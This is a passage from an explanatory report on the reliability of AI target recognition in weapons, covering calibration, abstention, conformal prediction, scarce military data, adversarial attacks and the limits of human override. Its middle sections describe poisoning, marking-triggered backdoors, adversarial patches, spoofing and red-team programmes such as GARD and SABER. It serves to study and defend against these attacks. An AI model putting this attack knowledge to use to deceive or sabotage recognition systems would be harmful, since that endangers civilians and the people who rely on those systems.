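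Averages can also hide a failure in the conditions that matter most. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), a study of land-cover mapping from optical and radar images, therefore checks calibration separately for cloudy and cloud-free areas. Target recognisers need similar checks for each season, sensor and viewing angle, but radar research does not always include them. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) presents a large general-purpose radar model and tests it on twelve benchmarks, but acknowledges that it addresses calibration only indirectly and has not established robustness to a change of sensor.

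A change in the proportion of targets would make a recogniser's confidence scores inaccurate, even if every image looked familiar. Suppose engineers calibrate the recogniser on a set in which half the objects are targets, so that 99 per cent confidence means odds of 99 to 1 that the object is a target. If only 1 object in 100 is a target in the drone's search area, the same evidence gives even odds. The display would still show 99 per cent when the true probability was 50 per cent.

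### Unfamiliar objects and the option to abstain

Another approach is to detect inputs that the network was not trained to classify. Engineers score how much an image differs from the training data, for example by measuring the distance between its features and those of the training images, and reject any image whose score exceeds a threshold. An older method rejects objects that the network classifies with low confidence. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that this method assumes unknown objects will get low probabilities in every known class.

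That assumption is weakest for objects that closely resemble a known class. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) found in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that many methods accept such objects with high confidence, and that a stronger underlying network can make the problem worse. Their method, which checks whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class, substantially reduced these errors in tests that included photographs of birds and aircraft. A military equivalent might be an armoured ambulance built on the hull of a troop carrier.

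*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) reports a test closer to weapons, using radar range profiles, which record the strength of the echo at each distance, with added jamming. The system accepted 99.75 per cent of known targets and scored 90.53 per cent for separating known from unknown objects. The second figure means that, given one known and one unknown object drawn at random, the system would rate the unknown one as more unusual about nine times in ten. A commander would need to know the share of unknown objects that the system rejected at its chosen threshold, which this score does not measure. The known targets also came from only three classes.

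The difficulty of such a test depends on what the testers count as unfamiliar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) includes a useful range of unfamiliar inputs for radar, from random noise and pictures of everyday objects to known military vehicles at a higher viewing angle. A system that rejects all the noise may still accept a known vehicle at the new angle and mislabel it.

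Rejection is one form of abstention, which means that a system declines to decide a case and normally passes it to an operator. Researchers measure abstention by coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. The drone flagged 198 objects, half of them false alarms. If a stricter threshold left the system to decide 100 of them, of which 95 were real targets, coverage would be about 51 per cent and selective risk would fall from 50 per cent to 5. The operator would need time to judge the other 98, only four of which would be real targets.

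Rejecting low-confidence answers works only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. If a change of scene makes false alarms and real targets score alike, a stricter threshold removes both in equal proportion, so if half the engagements were wrong before, half of the remaining ones will still be wrong. *ShiftGuard* treats selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) as undefined rather than zero when a classifier accepts nothing, so a system cannot get a perfect safety score by always abstaining.

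There is also a theoretical limit. If the shift from training conditions can take any form, a guarantee requires either assumptions about its structure or a willingness to "give up on committing to an action everywhere", as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) puts it. The same paper describes a related approach that can reject a whole set of test data at once. A military unit arriving in a new region could use this approach to compare a sample of local imagery with the training data, and leave automatic recognition off if the two differed too much.

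### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a list of possible labels and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. Engineers start with a trained network and a separate calibration set, say 999 labelled images. For each image, they record how far the network's confidence in the true class fell short of 100 per cent. To allow an error rate of 1 per cent, they take the 990th smallest shortfall as the cutoff. For a new image, the system lists every class whose shortfall is no larger than the cutoff. The list will include the true class at least 99 per cent of the time, however poor the network is. A weapon could be set to fire only when the list contains a single class and that class is a valid target.

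The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that the calibration images and the future images could swap places without changing their statistics. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee held on familiar medical images but failed on images from a different setting. It also failed when the researchers resampled the familiar images to change only the mix of diagnoses. The paper suggests that a hospital adjust the calibration set to match past patient records, but a commander has no such records for the mix of tanks, tractors and buses in the next valley.

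*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies the method to an easier aerial problem, since runways don't move and engineers can photograph them in advance. For less predictable settings, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data to address distribution shift. This could be practical for armed forces, whose drones collect plenty of unlabelled video. However, unlabelled images cannot show that the pickup trucks in them are now being used by the other side.

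Even a valid guarantee may not suit a weapon, because it applies to all objects on average. A 99 per cent guarantee over 10,000 objects allows 100 errors, and every ambulance in the area could be among them. It also allows the 99 false alarms in the drone example. Engineers could instead calibrate on non-targets alone and set a maximum error rate of 1 in 9,900, but they would then need at least 9,899 calibration images of non-targets, all representative of the place where the weapon will be used. With fewer images, the cutoff calculation would make the system put every class on every list.

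The method can also fail by producing long lists. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) observes that, for engineering predictions, a guarantee is of limited use if the range of answers becomes too wide to inform a decision. A list containing "tank, truck, bus" probably includes the right answer, but the system can only use it to refer the case to an operator.

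### Combining sensors

A second sensor could in principle solve the base-rate problem. Suppose an infrared camera and a radar each detect 99 per cent of targets and wrongly flag 1 per cent of other objects, and the weapon requires both to agree. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 1 in 10,000, and the drone makes about 98 correct detections and one false alarm. That meets the 1-in-100 standard, though the drone misses about one more target than it would with a single sensor.

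The sensors' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the radar repeats one in ten of the camera's false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, and about ten false alarms accompany the 98 correct detections. Two sensors may both mistake a tractor for a tank because both vehicles are hot and made of metal. The Patriot batteries that reinforced each other's mistakes in 2003 had a similar weakness. Researchers therefore need to measure how often sensors are wrong about the same object, as well as how often each is wrong.

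Data for doing this are starting to appear. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) provides 3,726 samples of camouflaged vehicles, including tanks and missile vehicles in metal and plastic versions. The test set contains a fifth of them, about 745 samples, which is far too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 9,900.

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) points out that the small, expendable drones most common in Ukraine cannot spare the weight, power and computing that each extra sensor requires. He also reports that the best object detectors able to run on such drones perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Larger weapons have more room for both remedies.

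### The shortage of military data

The most direct way to handle distribution shift is to train on more varied images. Liu and colleagues' 96.4 per cent came from training on every scene and angle in the test. But the whole project took nearly two years, including six months for eight people to gather the data and about four months for 14 labellers and two inspectors to annotate it. The researchers used civilian vehicles, which they could place as they liked, and they could not do the same with an opposing army's missile launchers. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, a set of American radar images from the 1990s on which recent methods score nearly 99 per cent.

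Civilian developers have a large advantage in data. According to Steckler, the driverless-car company Waymo has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. He quotes an Army project manager who said in 2024 that the Army's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that much military imagery is also secret or shows rare events and restricted equipment. Public photographs are a poor replacement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that most of the public photographs in its own military collection were high-quality pictures with the vehicle in the centre, so its researchers added frames from three videos filmed in Ukraine.

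Recognisers trained on civilian images are a possible alternative, but they performed poorly in a recent test. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames filmed at military sites in France and Norway. The frames were unpublished, so no detector could have trained on them. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car, yet the best scored 29.3 out of 100. Under a stricter scoring rule, none scored above 10 on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air.

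Further training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score on aerial views from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on ground views from 26.9 to 18.9. Some of the low scores reflect the marking scheme, which penalised a detector for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box it drew around the tank. The researchers concluded that training on military images remains crucial. They also called the meaning of "reasonable performance" an open question, and Directive 3000.09 does not answer it either.

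Synthetic images are cheaper than real ones, and they help. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add camouflage to the vehicles in their training pictures, which raised the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9. Adding plain black bars to the pictures instead raised it to 62.6, so almost half of the gain may have come simply from training on partly hidden vehicles.

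The results were worse for multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several types of sensor. The edited images lowered the average score from 75.4 to 70.9, although the difference is within the variation between training runs. The researchers suspect that the editing model had been trained on little of this specialised material. After they tuned the model on 14 image pairs made from real examples, the score rose to 76.5. The benefit of synthetic data therefore depended on what its makers knew about real camouflage, and they can't include patterns that an enemy has not yet invented. Synthetic images also differ from real ones in their backgrounds, sensors and arrangement of scenes, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026).

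Real data also go out of date, because armies change their equipment and camouflage, sometimes to defeat recognisers. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all still camouflaged. Developers could retrain the system on new images, but Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in which fixing one problem creates others. For instance, driverless cars trained on crash data swerved so hard to avoid collisions that they caused more.

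### What recognition cannot settle

Some facts about a target cannot be determined from an image. A recogniser might correctly identify every tank in a field, but their appearance would not show which ones belonged to the formation an operator had chosen. It might also correctly identify a building when the image does not show who uses it. The school building in Minab was inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The outlet also cites a CNN report, based on people briefed on preliminary findings, that Central Command had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. If that is right, the error was in a record of the building's use, and better recognition of buildings would not necessarily have corrected it.

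People are even harder to recognise correctly. Steckler counts telling combatants from noncombatants as a contextual decision, which requires more than detecting familiar categories. He notes that systems combining images with language-based reasoning might help, but they are still mostly limited to simulations and demonstrations.

The law of war forbids attacks on people who have clearly shown that they intend to surrender. A camera can detect raised hands or a white cloth, but the same gesture may be a wave, a signal to other soldiers or a trick, and a wounded soldier may be unable to raise his hands. Engineers also need labelled examples to train a recogniser and check its confidence. If labellers cannot agree on whether a soldier in a picture is surrendering, engineers have no correct answer to compare with the recogniser's output.

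## Testing against an opponent who adapts

A recogniser can lose accuracy when the scene, sensor or season changes. An enemy can also lower its accuracy deliberately, by looking for the images, signals or records that a weapon handles badly and supplying more of them. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" and tells the armed services to use AI that is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". An adversarial attack changes the data a model learns from or receives in order to cause an error.

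### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose a recogniser mislabels one image in 10,000 in ordinary tests. An enemy who has a copy of it can try out paint schemes, nets and panels on pictures of his own trucks until one combination fools it. If each attempt has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of success, he has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works in 10,000 attempts, and more than 99 per cent in 50,000. If he then uses that combination on all his trucks, the recogniser's error rate on them could approach 100 per cent while its score on the original test stays the same.

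Searching for such changes by random trial is slow. An attacker who can inspect a neural network can instead calculate how changing each pixel would affect its scores, and use this to find a change that causes an error. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the attacker can usually find one too small for a person to notice. Researchers therefore use a stricter measure, robust accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if no change within a stated limit makes the network mislabel it.

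The attacker's purpose matters as much as his success rate. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, an official at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gave the example of a sticker that makes a recogniser mistake a tank for a school bus. That error protects the tank. An NDTV article on the same research describes the reverse error, in which "visual noise" makes a recogniser mistake a bus full of passengers for a tank, and this produces an unintended engagement. An enemy might want that because friendly fire and civilian deaths damage the side that fired. More often, he probably just wants the other side to waste its missiles on plywood decoys. Striking an empty decoy arguably still fits the Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement, since nobody meant to hit a decoy, but it does little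 harm unless people are nearby.

### Where an enemy can interfere

An opponent can attack more than the recogniser. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for companies interested in a DARPA programme, marks eight points of attack between the battlefield and the running model. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media that work on the subject had been "overly focused on the model" (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*).

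An enemy who corrupts a target recogniser's training data (poisoning) can make it less accurate overall, which testers should notice. He could instead plant a backdoor, so that the recogniser behaves normally until a particular marking appears, then labels whatever carries the marking as a target. He may not need to break into a database to do this, because he can arrange what the other side's drones film.

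An opponent could tamper with a weapon's supply chain. Weapon makers buy chips, cameras and software, and may start from a model that someone else trained. A tampered part could shut the weapon down, carry a backdoor, or alter the list of objects that the weapon may attack. Ordinary trials might miss the tampering if it took effect only in certain places or after a certain date.

An opponent can blind the weapon by dazzling its camera or jamming its radar with noise, or use false echoes, heat sources and dummy vehicles to give it something to attack. If the weapon has already locked on to a real target, interference could also make its tracker jump to a car beside the target.

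**Navigation and communications.** Jamming cuts a drone off from satellites or its operator, and its response depends on how its makers programmed it. Spoofing is more dangerous because the drone keeps operating with a false position. If its orders are to attack any armoured vehicle inside a set area, a false position shifts the area it actually attacks, perhaps onto a friendly unit. False messages on a data link could have the same effect by changing the coordinates or keeping an abort order from reaching the drone.

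An opponent can manipulate the model's input by putting a pattern on an object or altering pixels between the camera and the computer. Either can hide a target or make the model label something else as a target. To prepare, the opponent might send the model many inputs and use its outputs to build a copy good enough to practise on.

An enemy can combine these attacks, for example by jamming the link so that no operator is watching and then showing the drone a decoy. Bastian's briefing found no work that had combined physical, electronic, cyber and AI attacks as a real opponent would.

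### Training, cross-checks and records

Adversarial training is the oldest defence still in wide use. During training, a program repeatedly searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image with the correct label. This makes the network more resistant to the kinds of change the program searched for, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Progress has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reports 74 per cent accuracy on adversarially changed images from a standard set of thumbnail pictures, where accuracy on unchanged images is close to 100 per cent. The changes in that test are barely perceptible, and the network has only ten classes to choose from.

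A weapon can also compare its sensors' readings. A printed pattern that makes a camera mistake a bus for a tank doesn't change the bus's heat or radar echo, so a system that requires its sensors to agree would reject the false tank. But the earlier estimate that two sensors could cut false alarms to 1 in 10,000 assumed that their errors were independent, and a careful enemy can make the errors coincide by putting a heater and metal reflectors in a decoy. Cross-checks still make deception harder, which matters if the enemy needs hundreds of decoys. They help small drones least, because small drones carry fewer sensors. In Bastian's plan, the test drone has an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one, while the ground vehicle also has satellite navigation, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

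Data provenance means keeping a record of where each training image came from, who labelled it and what happened to it afterwards. Engineers compute a digital fingerprint of each file when they collect it, and a later mismatch reveals tampering. They can apply the same method to models and software updates. If they discover that a source was corrupt, they can use the record to identify which models to retrain. Provenance records cannot expose a scene that the enemy staged, because the photograph is authentic and only the label is wrong.

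### Certified robustness and its limits

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a given size can alter the network's answer. For large image networks the main method is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and reports the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that this label stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

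R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the certified radius. To compare a change with it, square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the added noise, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.
- pA is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label.
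- pB is the probability that it gives a noisy copy the runner-up label.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

When an attacker shifts an image by a distance d, its noisy copies shift by the same distance, and the proof uses the fact that they still mostly overlap with the original copies if d is small compared with σ. With two labels, any network with the same pA still gives the original label with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. The label can flip only when this minimum falls to one half, which happens when d reaches σΦ⁻¹(pA), again 1.16. This is also the largest distance that can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone, because for any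 larger change some network with the same pA and pB would give a different answer. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a real network, so the system has to estimate it by sampling. To be 99.9 per cent sure that pA is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same label. That is a lot of computing for a small drone that must examine many objects a second. The noise also lowers accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes:

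| Certified radius | Correct and certified at that radius | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.16 is small. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, it covers changes of about 30 steps to each of 100 pixel values, or about 9 steps to each of 1,000. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. Brightening every one of them by a single step is a change of 1.52, which is outside the guarantee, although the network would very likely still get that picture right.

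Suppose an enemy parks a dummy tank in an empty field. If it covers 50 by 50 pixels and differs from the grass by 50 steps in each colour, the change is about 17, almost 15 times the certified radius. A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because the formula guarantees only that very similar pictures will get the same label, whether or not that label is correct. If the network labels the dummy a tank, smoothing certifies "tank" for all the nearby pictures too. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the wrong answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of smoothing to other shapes of region, but a region of altered pixels around a photograph is still a poor description of what an army can build out of wood, canvas and heaters.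 The guarantee is better suited to small tampering with the data between a sensor and a computer.

### Defences that failed

Defences without a proof have a bad record. Typically, researchers propose a defence, test it against known attacks and report good results, and then someone who has read the paper designs an attack specifically for that defence. Cohen and colleagues cited four papers from 2017 and 2018 that broke earlier defences in this way. In one of them, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the calculation that attackers use to find harmful changes, which left the network's errors in place but made them harder to locate. The researchers replaced the disrupted part with a smooth approximation and defeated six of the seven completely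 and the other partly.

Later researchers knew about this and tried to attack their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences, most of which had been tested this way, and got around all of them. They attributed this to incomplete testing. The inventor of a defence has little reason to spend months trying to break it, and may not be very good at attacking. The pattern recurred with language models when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

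Adversarial training has held up better than most defenses. Careful attackers lower its measured robustness but don't eliminate it. Still, no general solution had appeared by 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, described many AI-enabled platforms as still vulnerable to digital, cyber and physical attacks when it announced a contract to attack military AI. Kitware has a commercial interest in this view because it sells this kind of evaluation, but the published research gives little reason to disagree.

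A contractor's own report that its system resists attack gives a weapons buyer little assurance unless independent attackers have seen the defence and had time to try to defeat it.

### GARD

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in early 2019. In describing the programme, DARPA called the field "increasingly pessimistic" about finding defences as effective as the attacks, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019). GARD aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and to build defences that work against broad categories of attack. Contractors included IBM, Google Research, MITRE and the University of Chicago, and Intel led a four-year project with Georgia Tech.

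The most visible results are tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four that anyone can use:

- Armory, a virtual testbed that runs repeatable trials of a defence against known attacks;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme;
- APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places;
- a Google collection of practice defences on which researchers can learn to find flaws.

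MeriTalk reported that the programme's manager compared this openness to cryptography, where designs improve because outsiders are free to attack them. The comparison is fair for methods but weaker for particular weapons, because an army that published its target-recognition system would give the enemy a copy on which to practise attacks.

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. In a March 2024 talk, Turek said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's report of the talk gives no figure for how well any of them protects a weapon. GARD made it easier to find weaknesses in a defence, but it did not produce a guarantee of robustness.

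### SABER

GARD worked mostly on models and datasets. Its successor in practice, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to attack whole vehicles in the field. DARPA opened the 24-month programme to bidders in March 2025. After four months of preparation, a red team (people authorised to play the enemy) is to spend nine months testing an autonomous ground vehicle and nine months testing a drone, with four experiments in each period.

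At least three contracts are public, worth about $12.6 million together. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million on 1 February 2026, according to an award notice copied by the contract-tracking site BidPulsar. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported $3.9 million for BAE Systems the same month, and Kitware announced $4 million in May. DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise. If the 24 months began with the February awards, the first exercise would not end until early 2027.

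Bastian's briefing does explain how DARPA plans to score the red team. Let B be the vehicle's performance without interference and N its performance under attack, so that P = N/B is the share of performance that survives. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each put on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Red-team effectiveness is then

1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

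A ground vehicle that averages 20 kilometres an hour when undisturbed and 5 under attack has a P of 0.25. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, the score is 2.4. A faster, cheaper or more damaging attack raises the score. DARPA requires a 20 per cent improvement from the first experiment to the third, and hopes for 40 per cent by the fourth.

This is a reasonable way to measure sabotage but a poor way to measure the risk of unintended engagements. Performance is measured by average speed for the ground vehicle and mission success for the drone. On a strike mission, a drone that crashed in a field and a drone that hit an ambulance would each count as one failure. The briefing lists redirecting the drone through its incoming data as a method of attack, so the experiments could show how often this works if someone records which object the drone went for. DARPA could add that count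 with almost no extra effort.

### What an operational red team does

An operational AI red team attacks a complete system in conditions like those it will fight in. Take a drone that hunts armoured vehicles.

The team begins with a threat model, a written statement of what the enemy wants, what he knows and what he can reach. An enemy who has recovered a crashed drone may be able to copy its recogniser, while one who has only watched the drones attack must guess how they choose targets. The directive limits the tests to countermeasures that are "realistic and practicable", so somebody has to decide which ones qualify, and a weapon can pass easily if that person fails to think of what an enemy might try.

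Next, the team traces the steps from what the drone senses to the warhead's detonation and looks for the easiest place to interfere. It can test thousands of variations in simulation, then take the best few to a test range. There it flies the same mission with and without interference while varying distance, light and angle, because without a baseline nobody could tell a successful attack from an ordinary recognition error. For every run, the team should record whether the drone missed its target, broke off, requested operator input or targeted the wrong object, and whether an operator noticed.

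The developers then fix what they can, and the red team attacks again. The red team has to know what the fix was so that it can design attacks against it. Repeating the old attack shows only whether the fix stops that attack, and relying on such tests was the mistake behind many of the failed defences. The team should also repeat the missions without interference, in case the fix has made ordinary recognition worse. Developers and the red team need to repeat this process for weapons in service when the enemy changes his methods.

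When SABER began, the Pentagon had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, no suitable test ground and no adequate tools, according to Bastian's briefing. *Safe and Effective* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the department give testers and contractors common simulation tools, possibly including models of enemy threats. This would save money and make results comparable. But every contractor could then prepare for the same simulated enemy, so red teams would need to keep some attacks secret.

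### Do laboratory attacks work in the field?

DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* page that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that researchers usually test them in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield. A pattern tuned to one network may fail on another, and rain, mud, distance or a slight turn of the vehicle may stop it from working.

Physical experiments partly support the sceptics. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) reports that black and white stickers on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. But *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (Lu and colleagues, 2017) found that two common detectors, which must find the sign in a wider scene, still recognised it.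 The later APRICOT study used just over 1,000 outdoor photographs of 60 printed patches, each designed to make detectors report an object that was not there. The patches were much less reliable than in simulation, but some still produced the chosen false object, occasionally on detectors that the patch designers had no access to. An enemy therefore can't count on any one printed pattern, but he can put up many, and a weapon that searches a wide area may attack the wrong thing if only one of them works.

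The war in Ukraine provides better evidence, though mostly about cruder methods. Russia fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of American rocket launchers within weeks, the Washington Post reported in August 2022. Russian jamming cut the hit rate of satellite-guided Excalibur shells to under 10 per cent, according to Ukrainian assessments the Post described in 2024. Ukrainian forces have also fed false satellite positions to Russian Shahed drones, which probably misled some of those that strayed into Belarus in late 2024.

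These cases show that armies deceive weapons on a large scale when it is cheap, and that this has sent some weapons to places nobody chose, though none of the cases involved an attack on a learned recogniser. The wooden launchers apparently fooled the people watching the drone video, which suggests that human approval doesn't reliably protect against decoys. If a plywood launcher can also fool a learned recogniser, an opponent doesn't need a mathematically optimised sticker to do it.

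The sceptics are therefore right about tiny pixel changes, which have received far more academic attention than their military importance justifies, but their argument does not extend to deception in general. Decoys, camouflage, spoofing and jamming deserve most of the testing effort, and printed patterns should be included because they are so easy to try. SABER covers part of this, since its briefing illustrates decoys and camouflage against an infrared recogniser. But it excludes electronic attacks whose effects do not involve the AI, so another team would presumably have to test for a false satellite position that sends an ordinary autopilot to the wrong village.

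## Giving operators a real chance to stop an error

Human approval did not stop Russia from firing cruise missiles at wooden decoy rocket launchers, but American officials still cite it as a safeguard against mistakes by AI. In spring 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The law holds commanders responsible for those decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in making them. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether it is enough depends largely on how much time operators have and what they can find out in that time.

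### The steps of an override

To stop a mistaken attack, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene and use the right control. The command then has to reach the weapon in time to stop the attack. Any of these steps can fail. The crew of the Vincennes noticed the airliner but misunderstood what it was doing, and the officer who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 may have used a control without knowing what it would set off. If each of the five steps independently succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the override would succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

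The time available is easiest to calculate for air defence. Suppose a radar detects a threat 15 km away that is closing at 300 metres a second, and the defenders must intercept it at least 3 km out. The threat covers the 12 km between those points in 40 seconds, and the operator's check and the interception must both happen in that time. If eight threats appear at once and one operator checks them all, the operator has at most 5 seconds for each.

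If the software needs 5 seconds to form and classify a track, and the interceptor needs 3 seconds to fly out to 3 km, the operator has only 32 of the 40 seconds, or 4 seconds for each of the eight. A threat twice as fast would cut the original 40 seconds to 20. A radar that could detect it 3 km further out would add 10 seconds to the original 40, so better sensors can give operators more time as well as better information.

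When an operator runs out of time to decide, the outcome depends on the weapon's default. A weapon that needs approval for each shot holds its fire, and a real missile may get through, while a weapon that fires unless someone objects goes ahead with a mistaken shot. The ship and base defences that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review can fire unless someone objects, and they face the attacks that leave an operator the least time per target.

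Operators of weapons that hunt ground targets usually have more time to decide. A loitering drone can circle while its operator looks again, as long as it has battery power and the target stays in view. The attacker may miss an opportunity by waiting, but a parked truck poses no immediate threat to the drone's operator. The argument that people are too slow to check a machine is therefore much stronger for missile defence than for most attacks on vehicles and buildings.

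### Experiments on automation bias

Hawley found automation bias, or undue trust in a machine, among Patriot's crews. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias can cause. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission is following the machine's wrong advice. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

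The largest military experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. The paper concludes that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much.

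The figures support that conclusion only indirectly, because they include every switch, even those from a wrong answer to a right one. The participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, little better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system he believes engineers have tested.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In the subset of these trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for practice scores and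 other differences.

The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the experiment can't show this. They were already much better at the task in practice, with 77 per cent correct against the civilians' 52 per cent, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for that difference. They also took the test three years after the civilians, and they were students answering a survey for a little course credit. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, which may matter more to an operator who monitors a weapon and acts only when something looks wrong.

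The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures look inflated, because the paper counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The AI must have been right in about 258 of the 516 cadet trials, yet the paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. In most of those 229 trials, the cadet's first answer was probably already right, so there was nothing to change.

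People deferred much more in a harder task. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each trial, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

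When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time and became more confident, although its agreement carried no information. The researchers stress that the task does not model real targeting. But participants never learned whether they had been right, and a drone operator may also have to judge an ambiguous picture without finding out for days, if ever, whether he was correct.

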